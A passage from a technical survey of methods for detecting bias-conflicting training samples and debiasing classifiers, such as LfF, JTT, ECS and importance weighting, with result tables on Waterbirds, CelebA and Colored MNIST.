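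LfF does not reliably beat standard training in later comparisons. In one setting reported in *BiasEdit* (2026), it classified 54.6% of conflicting samples correctly, against 54.5% for standard training, and did about eight points worse on aligned samples. In another setting, it did worse on both kinds. The method also depends on the network learning the bias before the task. Mucsányi and colleagues note that LfF fails when the task on Colored MNIST is to name the colour, because the biased model then learns the task itself.

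### Training twice

JTT gets by without a special loss or a second network running in parallel:

1. Train an *identification model* with standard training for $T$ epochs.
2. Put every training sample that it misclassifies into an *error set* $E$.
3. Train a final model with standard training on a dataset that contains each sample in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other sample once.

The final model minimizes

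$$J(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y) \; + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is standard training. Liu and colleagues chose $T$ and $\lambda$ for each dataset using a small validation set with group labels. They used 60 epochs and 100 copies for Waterbirds, one epoch and 50 copies for CelebA, and two epochs and six copies for both language tasks.

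Stopping early matters because a network trained for long enough will fit the minority samples too, leaving the error set empty. This happens even when the network has learned nothing useful about them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes networks that often classified every minority training sample correctly but did badly on minority groups in test data. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces such memorisation to a small set of neurons.

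Stopping too early is also a problem, since a network that has hardly learned anything makes errors on all kinds of samples. When Liu and colleagues varied $T$ between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high from 40 to 60 epochs and lower on either side. Theory offers limited help in choosing when to stop. In the linear analysis of Fazla and Hashemi, the network's score for the correct label of a conflicting sample falls at the start of training, but if the shortcut is strong enough, the fall begins to slow immediately. This suggests that the period for collecting errors is limited, but does not determine when it ends.

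The next table gives worst-group accuracy on the four datasets. It includes CVaR DRO, which concentrates at every step on the samples with the highest loss. Group DRO is the only method in the table that needs group labels for the training data.

| Dataset | Standard training | CVaR DRO | LfF | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
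| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments-WILDS | 57.4% | 60.5% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

Across four datasets, JTT improved worst-group accuracy by a mean of 16 points and closed a mean of 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO, though average accuracy fell. The share of the gap it closed was 75% on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA, 48% on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments-WILDS. The CivilComments-WILDS result is less impressive than it looks, because Liu and colleagues mention that simply balancing the two labels gives about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO, so finding minority samples may be unnecessary on that dataset.

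### What the error sets contain

The four datasets come with group labels, so Liu and colleagues could check which samples JTT had selected. For the group with the lowest accuracy under standard training, *recall* is the share of that group's training samples that end up in the error set, and *precision* is the share of the error set that belongs to that group.

| Dataset | Share of training data | Precision | Recall |
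|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments-WILDS | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

JTT selects most of the worst group but also many other samples. On Waterbirds, the error set has roughly 257 images, including 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues also report each group's *enrichment*, its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. We can use these figures to estimate the makeup of the final model's training data when each selected image appears 100 times.

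| Group | Training data | Enrichment | Error set | Data for the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 15.9 | 19% | 16% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 7.0 | 27% | 23% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 2.4 | 52% | 48% |
| Landbird on land | 73% | 0.02 | 1–2% | 13% |

About half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned. These samples help JTT. When Liu and colleagues removed them, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. They also used the true group labels to upweight exactly the bias-conflicting samples, which gave 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT.

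The likely reason is that waterbirds are the rarer class, so an undertrained network tends to classify birds as landbirds. Upweighting the error set corrects for this class imbalance as well as for the background. Upweighting only the bias-conflicting samples would not correct for the imbalance, even if they were detected perfectly. Some of JTT's gains may therefore come from something other than removing a shortcut.

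The other datasets give more reason for caution. In CelebA, enrichment is 10.4 for blond men and 5.4 for blond women, while non-blond women are almost absent from the error set. Blond faces make up 15% of the training data but roughly 85% of the error set. In CivilComments-WILDS, toxic comments have an enrichment of about 8.5 whichever identity they mention. Non-toxic comments that mention an identity, where the supposed shortcut gives the wrong answer, appear at less than a tenth of their usual rate. In both datasets, JTT seems to have found mostly examples with the rare label. In MultiNLI, selection is weak for every group, with a maximum enrichment of 2.2, and JTT's gain is also the smallest there.

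The mix of groups in the error set appears to matter much more than the particular images. When Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only to 86.0%.

Low precision may also be tolerable because repeating a majority sample that the model already classifies correctly does little harm. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) gives this reason for a different detector, which flagged about twice as many Waterbirds images as there are minority samples. Retraining still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, but this result comes from one run on one dataset.

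### Moving weights or a fixed set

LfF and JTT both need an auxiliary model that has learned the shortcut and little else. LfF uses GCE to keep the model in that state throughout training, whereas JTT trains an ordinary model and stops it early. This explains why JTT can train its identification model with cross-entropy, even though Nam and colleagues found LfF useless on Colored MNIST when its biased model was trained that way. LfF's biased model went on training and learned some of the digits, whereas JTT uses its identification model only once, early in training.

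LfF and JTT also treat aligned samples differently. LfF can reduce an aligned sample's weight almost to zero, and it revises every weight as the networks change. JTT gives samples in the error set a weight of $\lambda$ and all others a weight of 1, and these weights stay fixed until training ends.

JTT had higher worst-group accuracy than LfF on all four datasets, although Liu and colleagues also tuned $q$ for LfF. On CivilComments-WILDS, the best value they found was 0.00001, which makes GCE practically identical to cross-entropy. Amplifying the bias apparently didn't help there, which is consistent with an error set made up mainly of the rarer label. Liu and colleagues suggest that updating two networks in alternation tends to destabilise training. This may partly explain why LfF did worse, but the two methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to confirm it.

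Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council*, argue that two-stage methods such as JTT depend on how far the biased model has converged and carry any selection errors into the second stage. They also argue that LfF may give conflicting samples too much weight. With two classes, a model that learns only from conflicting samples can still rely on the background by reversing the shortcut and calling every bird on land a waterbird.

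LfF's weights barely penalize such a reversal on any single image. If the biased model gives an aligned image a probability of 0.98 and the debiased model, having reversed the rule, gives it 0.01, the image's weight is only 0.004. But aligned images are numerous, so their small gradients may together prevent the reversal. Reversing the rule also helps much less on Colored MNIST, because knowing that a green digit is not the one usually paired with green still leaves nine possibilities. Luo, Huang and colleagues propose training the new model to agree with an ensemble of biased classifiers where the ensemble is right and to disagree where it is wrong, so that aligned samples keep contributing.

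### Why continual upweighting did less well

CVaR DRO is the more obvious way to help samples with a high loss. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), as *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) describes it, minimizes the expected loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set, instead of under the training distribution itself. In CVaR DRO, this set contains every reweighting of the $n$ training samples in which no single sample gets too much weight. With $\ell_i$ as the loss on sample $i$, the quantity to minimize is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR):

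$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1, \quad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

Maximizing puts as much weight as allowed on the samples with the highest losses, so CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. For Waterbirds with $\alpha = 0.2$, the 959 images with the highest losses share all of the weight equally, and the other 3,836 get none. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) notes that only the worst sample counts as $\alpha$ goes to zero.

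CVaR is appealing because it can bound the worst group's average loss without group labels. *DORO* (2021) sets $\alpha$ to the smallest group's share of the population, which makes CVaR at least as high as the average loss of any group, so reducing CVaR lowers this bound.

In practice, CVaR DRO beat standard training by only 0.1 to 3 points on three of the four datasets. On CelebA it gained 17 points but was still 17 points behind JTT. Liu and colleagues tracked which samples CVaR DRO selected. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of the selected samples varied between 1% and 10%, compared with a steady 19% in JTT's error set, and at some points the selection included only 20% of that group. On CelebA, CVaR DRO's precision was slightly higher than JTT's, but with $\alpha$ at 0.00852 the selection was so small that it included just 13% of the worst group, compared with nearly 95% for JTT.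 On MultiNLI, the worst group gradually dropped out of the selection.

These swings would be expected from a rule that selects samples by their current loss. Once the model begins to classify a minority sample correctly, the loss on that sample falls, so the sample leaves the selection and its weight drops to zero. The model can then drift back towards the shortcut until the loss rises again. By contrast, a sample in JTT's error set keeps its extra weight even after the model has learned it.

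Liu and colleagues tested the difference directly by changing JTT to rebuild the error set from the final model's mistakes every few epochs. They retuned the settings for each interval.

| Epochs between updates | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |

Updating the error set frequently removed most or all of JTT's advantage on Waterbirds. But updating it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%, slightly more than the 86.7% from never updating it, so the results support a weaker claim than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that keeping the error set fixed appears critical. The selected samples seem to need their extra weight for long enough to affect what the model learns, and after that a new error set does no obvious harm.

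The comparison is a little unfair to CVaR DRO on Waterbirds, where Liu and colleagues tried $\alpha$ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The smallest group makes up 1.2% of the training data, so the guarantee doesn't hold for any of these values. On CelebA they did try setting $\alpha$ to the smallest group's share, and this was the best setting they found, but worst-group accuracy was still only 64.4%.

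## More accurate detection of minority samples

A network with enough capacity eventually memorises the bias-conflicting samples, which are the exceptions to its shortcut. Its loss on them then drops to nearly zero, as its loss on aligned samples did much earlier, so few of them can still be found by their high loss. LfF tries to prevent this with a loss function that favours well-predicted samples, and JTT stops training before it happens. Zhao and colleagues tested how well each approach identifies the conflicting images in Colored MNIST and found that, at a strict cut-off, both miss most of them. Their detector, Effective bias-Conflicting Scoring (ECS), finds 85% of these images with almost no false alarms, but on photographs of celebrities it finds half of the conflicting images.

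### Precision, recall and average precision

Most detectors give each training sample a bias-conflicting score between 0 and 1. The simplest score is $1 - p(y \mid f(x))$, where $f$ is an auxiliary biased model. For example, if the model assigns the label "zero" a probability of 0.98 for a red zero and 0.01 for a green zero, their scores are 0.02 and 0.99. Once the model has memorised the green zero, its score may also fall to 0.02.

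The method then flags every sample whose score reaches a threshold τ. Liu and colleagues calculated precision and recall for the worst group alone, but here both cover all bias-conflicting samples. For example, Colored MNIST at a ratio of 98% has about 1,200 conflicting images. If a detector flags 1,000 images and 900 of them are conflicting, its precision is 90% and its recall is 75%.

A higher threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, so any single pair of figures depends on the threshold. *Average precision* summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the mean of the precision values measured at each conflicting sample when the samples are sorted from the highest score to the lowest. If a list of five samples has conflicting ones in first and third place, the two values are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 83%. A random order gives an average precision about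 equal to the share of conflicting samples, which is 2% for Colored MNIST at a ratio of 98% and 1% for Biased CelebA.

### Two models that check each other

ECS trains two auxiliary models with the same architecture and different random starting weights. Both see the same batches, and each counts as confident about a sample if it gives the true label a probability above a threshold η. What happens next depends on whether the two models agree:

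| Probability of the true label | Likely kind of sample | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Above η in both models | Aligned | Both models learn from it |
| At or below η in both models | Possibly conflicting | Both models ignore it |
| Above η in one model only | Conflicting, but memorised by that model | The confident model unlearns it |

Under *confident-picking*, Zhao and colleagues' rule for a single model, the model learns only from samples it already predicts well. This is a stricter version of the idea behind LfF's generalized cross-entropy (GCE), which shrinks the gradients of badly predicted samples but never removes them. Under GCE, a green zero keeps more of its gradient as the predicted probability of its label rises, so a little memorisation makes further memorisation easier. Confident-picking gives the green zero no gradient until that probability passes η.

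The probability can still pass η, because a model that trains on thousands of red zeros also learns something about the shape of a zero. Confident-picking would then treat the green zero as an aligned sample and reinforce it. ECS uses a second model to prevent this. If only one model has become confident, ECS subtracts the sample's loss from that model's training objective instead of adding it. The update then raises the loss on the sample (*gradient ascent*) and lowers the probability of "zero" again. Zhao and colleagues took the idea of deliberate forgetting from research on mislabelled data and call the whole procedure *peer-picking*.

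The other part of ECS is *epoch-ensemble*, which averages the scores over the whole of training. Zhao and colleagues record the probabilities from both models at regular checkpoints, usually once per epoch. With $K$ checkpoints and probabilities $p_k^A$ and $p_k^B$ for the true label, the final score is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[1 - \frac{p_k^A + p_k^B}{2}\right].$$

The next table follows a red zero and a green zero through four checkpoints, with η at 0.5. The probabilities are invented.

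| Checkpoint | Red zero: probabilities | Red zero: score | Green zero: probabilities | Green zero: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 and 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.03 and 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.97 and 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.60 and 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 and 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.98 |
| **Average** | | **0.10** | | **0.88** |

Both models are confident about the red zero from the start, so they keep learning from it. They do not learn from the green zero at first. By the second checkpoint, one model has begun to recognise it, but gradient ascent reverses this before the third. With τ at 0.8, the green zero's average score of 0.88 is high enough to flag it, but its score at the second checkpoint alone would not have been.

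In the unlearning step, gradient ascent should work best on samples that a model has only begun to memorise, because the gradient at the correct logit has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. This size is 0.4 when $p = 0.6$ but only 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. Gradient ascent does nothing when both models memorise the same sample, because ECS then treats the sample as aligned. The two models differ only in their starting weights, so they may well memorise the same conflicting images.

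The published pseudocode also does not show how training begins. An untrained network with ten classes gives each label a probability of about 0.1. If η is 0.5, neither model would be confident about any sample, so neither would ever learn. Presumably the auxiliary models need a short period of ordinary training first.

### Choosing the thresholds

If η is close to 0, the auxiliary models train on nearly everything, including the conflicting samples, and recall falls. If η is close to 1, they also discard aligned samples that are merely difficult. The models never learn these samples, which therefore keep high scores and lower precision. Zhao and colleagues set η to 0.5 for Colored MNIST, 0.1 for both versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10, and 0.9 for Biased Waterbirds and Biased CelebA. They relate the choice to the number of classes and the difficulty of the task. With two classes, random guessing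 gives the true label a probability of 0.5, so a useful threshold has to be higher. With ten classes, guessing gives it 0.1, so on Corrupted CIFAR-10 the models ignore only samples whose true label they give a lower probability than guessing would.

The other threshold, τ, decides which samples ECS flags, and Zhao and colleagues typically set it to 0.8. Suppose that both models give a conflicting sample a probability near 0 until some point in training and near 1 after it. Its score is then the share of checkpoints before that point, so ECS flags the sample only if the models have not memorised it before the last fifth of training. Zhao and colleagues chose a high value to prioritise precision, because the next training stage depends on the flagged set being reliable.

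On Colored MNIST at a ratio of 98%, ECS worked about equally well for a range of hyperparameter values around the chosen ones. This is reassuring, but detection is easiest on this dataset. Someone who doesn't know the bias and has no labels for it can't calculate precision or recall, and has to guess η from the number of classes and how hard the task seems.

### What each part contributes

Zhao and colleagues compared ECS with simpler detectors on Colored MNIST at a ratio of 98% and on Biased CelebA. They also used gradient alignment to train a final model on each detector's output. For these models, they chose thresholds that gave all the detectors similar precision (91% to 100% on Colored MNIST and 78% to 80% on Biased CelebA). AP is average precision, and accuracy is the final model's unbiased accuracy.

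| Detector | Colored MNIST: AP | Recall | Accuracy | Biased CelebA: AP | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 27.0% | 0.8% | 49.2% | 13.3% | 1.5% | 78.9% |
| Early stopping, as in JTT | 45.6% | 2.2% | 58.9% | 47.9% | 20.6% | 86.2% |
| GCE, as in LfF | 37.0% | 23.4% | 76.6% | 27.8% | 16.9% | 84.2% |
| Ordinary model, averaged over epochs | 53.8% | 5.5% | 62.7% | 46.5% | 16.2% | 82.8% |
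| GCE, averaged over epochs | 89.3% | 45.7% | 86.3% | 52.1% | 27.3% | 86.2% |
| Confident-picking, averaged over epochs | 95.0% | 67.9% | 88.9% | 61.5% | 39.6% | 87.9% |
| Full ECS | 98.8% | 84.8% | 89.5% | 67.6% | 50.0% | 89.1% |
| *Standard training, no detector* | | | 73.6% | | | 77.4% |

Averaging over epochs requires the least extra work of these changes and makes the largest difference. It raises the average precision of LfF's loss from 37.0% to 89.3% on Colored MNIST and from 27.8% to 52.1% on Biased CelebA. Compared with early stopping an ordinary model, averaging does about as well on Biased CelebA and better on Colored MNIST, without the need to find the right epoch. Replacing GCE with confident-picking adds another six to nine points. Using a second model adds 3.8 points on Colored MNIST and 6.1 on Biased CelebA, but requires training two networks. Using four models instead of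 two raises average precision on Colored MNIST only from 98.8% to 99.0%.

Memorisation makes the conflicting images hard to detect with the ordinary model. Although the network for Colored MNIST is small, with three hidden layers of 100 units each, its scores identify only 0.8% of the conflicting images (about ten of the 1,200) at a threshold strict enough for 91% precision.

### What recall does to the final model

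Training on those ten images produces a final model with 49.2% accuracy, far below the 73.6% of standard training. Gradient alignment gives the flagged images at least as much influence as all the others combined. It treats the roughly 1,190 conflicting images that the detector missed as aligned, so they lose weight along with the images that really are aligned. Accuracy exceeds that of standard training only once the detector's recall reaches a level somewhere between 5.5% and 23.4%.

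In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST with only 60 conflicting images and gave gradient alignment the true labels. It scored 60.0%. In the table, it scores 62.7% when the detector finds about 66 of 1,200 conflicting images. Poor recall therefore seems to make a moderately biased dataset about as hard to learn from as an extremely biased one.

Low recall does less harm on Biased CelebA, where a recall of 1.5% already gives slightly better accuracy than standard training, perhaps because the network starts from pretrained weights and has only two classes to separate. On both datasets, the gains shrink as recall improves. On Colored MNIST, raising recall from 67.9% to 84.8% adds 0.6 points of accuracy, and the true labels would add nothing, since gradient alignment scored 89.1% with them. On Biased CelebA, the true labels gave 92.3%, so ECS's mistakes lowered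 accuracy by about three points.

Average precision is an imperfect guide to these results. On Colored MNIST, early stopping has a higher average precision than GCE (45.6% against 37.0%), but GCE has ten times the recall at high precision, and its final model is nearly 18 points more accurate. The top of the ranking matters most when a method flags only samples with very high scores. The comparison slightly disadvantages early stopping, because JTT itself flags every misclassified sample, at a much lower precision.

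### Where ECS makes mistakes

With τ at 0.8, ECS gave the following results on the three synthetic datasets, with precision before the slash and recall after it:

| Bias ratio | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.5% / 70.0% | 96.3% / 92.4% | 99.2% / 94.2% |
| 98% | 99.9% / 84.8% | 92.3% / 94.2% | 98.3% / 94.9% |
| 99% | 99.8% / 89.3% | 87.6% / 93.2% | 97.3% / 95.0% |
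| 99.5% | 99.6% / 92.7% | 76.0% / 94.8% | 93.3% / 94.8% |

On Colored MNIST, recall improves as the bias gets stronger. The more biased versions probably contain too few conflicting images, such as green zeros, for the auxiliary models to learn digits from them. At 95% bias, ECS misses 900 of the 3,000 conflicting images.

On the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, the detector behaves similarly at every bias ratio, but its precision drops sharply at high ratios because there are fewer conflicting images to find. Given the dataset's 50,000 images, the table implies about 65 to 90 false alarms at every ratio. At 95%, there are also some 2,300 correct detections, whereas at 99.5% only 250 conflicting images exist, so a similar number of false alarms makes up a quarter of the flagged set. Any detector with a fixed false alarm rate loses precision in this way as the bias ratio rises, which is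 also when debiasing is most needed.

ECS does worse on the more realistic data. Its precision and recall are 77.7% and 65.2% on Biased Waterbirds, and 79.1% and 50.0% on Biased CelebA. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say that gradient alignment may suffer if the scores fail. They do not explain the errors on CelebA. Whether hair counts as blond is often a matter of opinion, so some aligned photographs may have a high loss because their labels are doubtful. Zhao and colleagues also note that when the training data has no shortcut, the method tends to flag hard samples instead.

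### Looking for the right moment

Nahon, Nguyen and Tartaglione (2023), in *Mining bias-target Alignment from Voronoi Cells*, also score samples at a single epoch, but they choose it automatically. They dispute the assumption that a network learns the shortcut first, so they look for the epoch at which the shortcut pulls misclassified samples furthest from their correct class.

The method uses the network's last internal representation of each image, a list of numbers that one can treat as a point in space. After each epoch, it averages the points of the correctly classified samples in each class to get the class centres. The boundary between two classes lies halfway between their centres. For every misclassified sample, the method measures how far the point lies beyond the boundary of its true class:

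$$d = \frac{2 \times \text{distance to the boundary}}{\lVert C_{\text{predicted}} \rVert + \lVert C_{\text{true}} \rVert}$$

Here $C$ is a class centre and $\lVert C \rVert$ is its distance from the origin. Suppose the centre of the zeros is at 2 on a line and the centre of the fours is at 10, so the boundary is at 6. The network misclassifies a green zero at 9 as a four because fours are usually green. This zero is 3 units past the boundary, and $d$ is 6/12, or 0.5. The division corrects for weight decay, which shrinks all distances during training. The method picks the epoch with the largest average $d$ and treats every sample misclassified in that epoch as conflicting. Misclassifying a green zero as a four also suggests that it has the colour of the fours.

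On Biased MNIST, which puts the digits on coloured backgrounds, the average distance peaked less than one epoch into training, then fell roughly in step with how well the network's errors matched the true colours. With a ratio of 99%, the full method reached 97.7% unbiased accuracy, compared with 88.4% for standard training. Reweighting alone reached 95.5%, and the rest of the gain came from a component that removes information about the bias from the representation.

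The method becomes unreliable at a ratio of 99.9%, where only 60 of 60,000 images conflict with the bias. Accuracy averaged 58.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 21.8 points. Nahon and colleagues suspect that large, noisy gradients obscure the moment the method tries to detect, and a learning rate ten times smaller did raise the average to 72.6%. But choosing that learning rate in advance would require knowing roughly how strong the bias is.

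Detecting minority samples with a single score is harder when the data contains two shortcuts. In Multi-Color MNIST, the left and right colours both predict the digit, but the left is more reliable. The table shows test accuracy by which colour conflicts with the digit.

| Conflicting colour | Standard training | LfF | Nahon and colleagues | ECS with gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
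| Right only | 97.1% | 4.7% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| Left only | 27.5% | 98.6% | 77.5% | 96.1% |
| Both | 5.2% | 5.1% | 24.1% | 24.3% |
| **Mean** | 57.4% | 52.0% | 73.1% | 77.5% |

LfF stops the network from relying on the left colour but makes it rely on the right one. The two newer methods do reasonably well on images where only one colour conflicts with the label, but both still misclassify about three-quarters of the images where both colours do. Such images are very rare in the training data.

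### The size of a sample's gradient

The score $1 - p$ uses only the network's output. Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient*, argue that the gradient with respect to the network's parameters contains more information about a sample. They train a biased model with GCE, compute each sample's cross-entropy gradient, and then train the final model on samples drawn with probability

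$$h(x_i, y_i) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell_i \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell_j \rVert}.$$

Sampling by gradient size doesn't require choosing a threshold or a number of copies, since samples with larger gradients are drawn more often. To save computation, Ahn and colleagues use only the gradient for the network's last layer. Ignoring that layer's constant terms, the size of this gradient is the usual score, the size of the prediction error, multiplied by the size of the sample's internal representation.

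Ahn and colleagues support the choice of gradient size with a toy problem that has a single parameter θ. Majority samples have the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta + a)^2$ and minority samples $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - a)^2$, so the majority pulls θ towards $-a$ and the minority towards $a$. They prove that sampling in proportion to gradient size is optimal here, in the sense that it minimises a quantity that bounds the test loss in their theory. If the majority makes up 98% of the data, standard training settles at $\theta = -0.96a$. The gradient sizes are then $0.04a$ for a majority sample and $1.96a$ for a minority one, a ratio of 1 to 49. Because majority samples are 49 times as common, sampling in proportion to gradient size draws from both groups equally often, without needing to know how large each group is.

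On Colored MNIST at a ratio of 99.5%, their method scored 96.9%, compared with 91.4% for LfF, 85.8% for JTT and 60.9% for standard training. All the methods used random colour changes as data augmentation, which directly weakens the shortcut. Without augmentation and with ordinary cross-entropy for the biased model, their method scored 84.9%. Switching only the loss to GCE raised this to 93.2%, and adding only augmentation raised it to 91.2%.

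On CelebA, they report a worst-group accuracy of 88.8% and an average accuracy of 88.6%. A model's average accuracy can't be lower than its worst-group accuracy, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different model. On CivilComments-WILDS, their worst-group accuracy was 70.6%, about one point above JTT.

Gradient size shares the main weaknesses of the loss. If the biased model memorises a conflicting sample, the prediction error goes to zero, and therefore so does the gradient. Mislabelled samples also have large gradients, and Ahn and colleagues explicitly restrict their method to data without such samples.

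### Clustering the network's features

Clustering methods group samples that lie close together. If a network relies on colour, its internal representations of red zeros should lie close together, and those of green zeros should lie elsewhere. GEORGE, a method from 2020, splits each class into clusters of these representations and then minimises the loss on the worst cluster. When Zhao and colleagues tested it, it did slightly better than standard training on Colored MNIST at 98% (76.2% against 73.6%) and slightly worse on the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 (29.5% against 30.4%). They attribute this to overfitting, since a network that has memorised the green zeros no longer separates them from the red ones. SPARE, a method from 2024, clusters the network's outputs after only one or two epochs, so someone again has to choose when to identify the minority samples.

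Clusters and losses also reflect both the task and the shortcut without separating them. Fazla and Hashemi found that the background can make a common-looking bird seem harder to classify than an unusual one, which is a reason to measure the difficulty of the bird and the background separately.

### Waiting until the network has memorised everything

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (August 2026) uses memorisation to detect minority samples. It argues that a trained network classifies aligned samples with a shared rule but fits each conflicting sample individually, which should make those fits more fragile. The method therefore blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. It needs only two predictions per image from a fully trained model, with no special loss function, stopping time or threshold on a continuous score.

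On Waterbirds, the blur changed the prediction for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The method found 169 of the 240 conflicting images but also flagged 293 aligned ones, for a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. JTT's error set had a recall of roughly 49% and a precision of roughly 46%, based on the group figures of Liu and colleagues.

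The second stage divides each class into flagged and unflagged images and draws equally from the four resulting sets:

| Group | Standard training | Detected groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Training with the detected groups achieves most of the gain in worst-group accuracy that true group labels would bring. But some of this gain may come from class balance, because sampling equally from the four groups also raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 50%, and there is no comparison with a model that only balances the two classes. Landbirds on water, which gain nothing from extra waterbirds, improved by 3 points, a quarter of the improvement with true labels. However, waterbirds on water did not improve,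 so class balance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The blur may also work for a different reason from the one the paper gives. It removes fine detail but keeps coarse structure and colour, so it may hide the bird and leave the lake. The network would then rely on the background, and its prediction would change exactly when the bird and the background indicate different classes. Preliminary tests found a weaker signal earlier in training, but this fits both explanations, because the blur can't make a correct prediction wrong if the network still misclassifies a landbird on water. The difference matters for other datasets, because if the shortcut is a fine texture, a blur would remove the shortcut and leave the object. Tests with other perturbations could show which explanation is right, but the paper reports one kind of blur at one strength, in a single run on a single dataset.

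*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* also concludes that recall matters more than precision, whereas Zhao and colleagues put precision first. False alarms do harm even on Waterbirds, where they fill so much of the flagged sets that waterbirds on land make up about 13% of the rebalanced data and landbirds on water about 9%, compared with 25% each under true labels. The same false-alarm rate would do much more harm at higher bias ratios. The blur flagged 6.4% of the aligned images in Waterbirds. On Colored MNIST at a 99.5% bias ratio, that rate would produce about 3,800 false alarms and, with the same recall, only about 210 correct detections.

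## Fixed sample weights and why their effect fades

Suppose a detector or a person with bias labels has found every bias-conflicting sample in the training data. The obvious next step is to give these samples a larger, fixed weight in the loss. This works roughly as intended in a small model. In a network that can fit every training sample, the weights matter early in training but gradually lose their effect, so the final model may be nearly as biased as one trained without them.

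### Plain reweighting

Let $N_a$ be the number of aligned samples and $N_c$ the number of conflicting ones. Plain reweighting, in the form that Zhao and colleagues use, minimizes

$$\frac{N_c}{\gamma N_a} \sum_{\text{aligned}} \ell(f(x), y) \; + \sum_{\text{conflicting}} \ell(f(x), y).$$

When $\gamma$ is 1, the two kinds of sample have the same total weight. On Colored MNIST at a bias ratio of 98%, each aligned image has a weight of 1,200/58,800, or about 0.02, so 49 red zeros count as much as one green zero.

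The justification comes from *importance weighting*, an old statistical technique for estimating an average over one distribution from samples of another. If the training data follows a distribution $p$ and the data of interest follows $q$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_q[\ell(x)].$$

The weighted loss on the biased data therefore has the same expected value as the ordinary loss on data from $q$. If $q$ is half aligned and half conflicting, aligned images get a weight of 0.5/0.98 = 0.51 and conflicting images get 0.5/0.02 = 25, again a ratio of 1 to 49.

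With two equally common classes, data of this kind is balanced, because the background no longer carries any information about the bird. With ten digits it is not, because half of the images would still have the colour paired with their digit, compared with 10% if colours were random. A model that uses only colour could reach an average weighted loss of 1.79, far worse than the 0.14 it gets on the original data but still better than the 2.30 of pure guessing. Setting $\gamma$ to 9 removes the remaining correlation and lowers the weight of an aligned image to 0.0023. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) builds this correction into its weights, which for $C$ classes are $\frac{1}{C\rho}$ for aligned samples and $\frac{C-1}{C(1-\rho)}$ for conflicting ones. On Colored MNIST, these weights are 0.10 and 45.

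If group labels are available, one can instead weight each sample by $1/\hat{p}_g$, where $\hat{p}_g$ is its group's share of the training data. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land then gets a weight of 86, and a landbird on land gets 1.4. This also gives the two classes equal total weight, which plain reweighting does not.

All of these schemes assume that the model has to fit some points less well in order to fit others better. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the example of a straight line fitted to curved data. The line has to miss some points, and the weights determine which ones. A network that can fit every point doesn't face this trade-off.

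### Cats, dogs and 17 sets of weights

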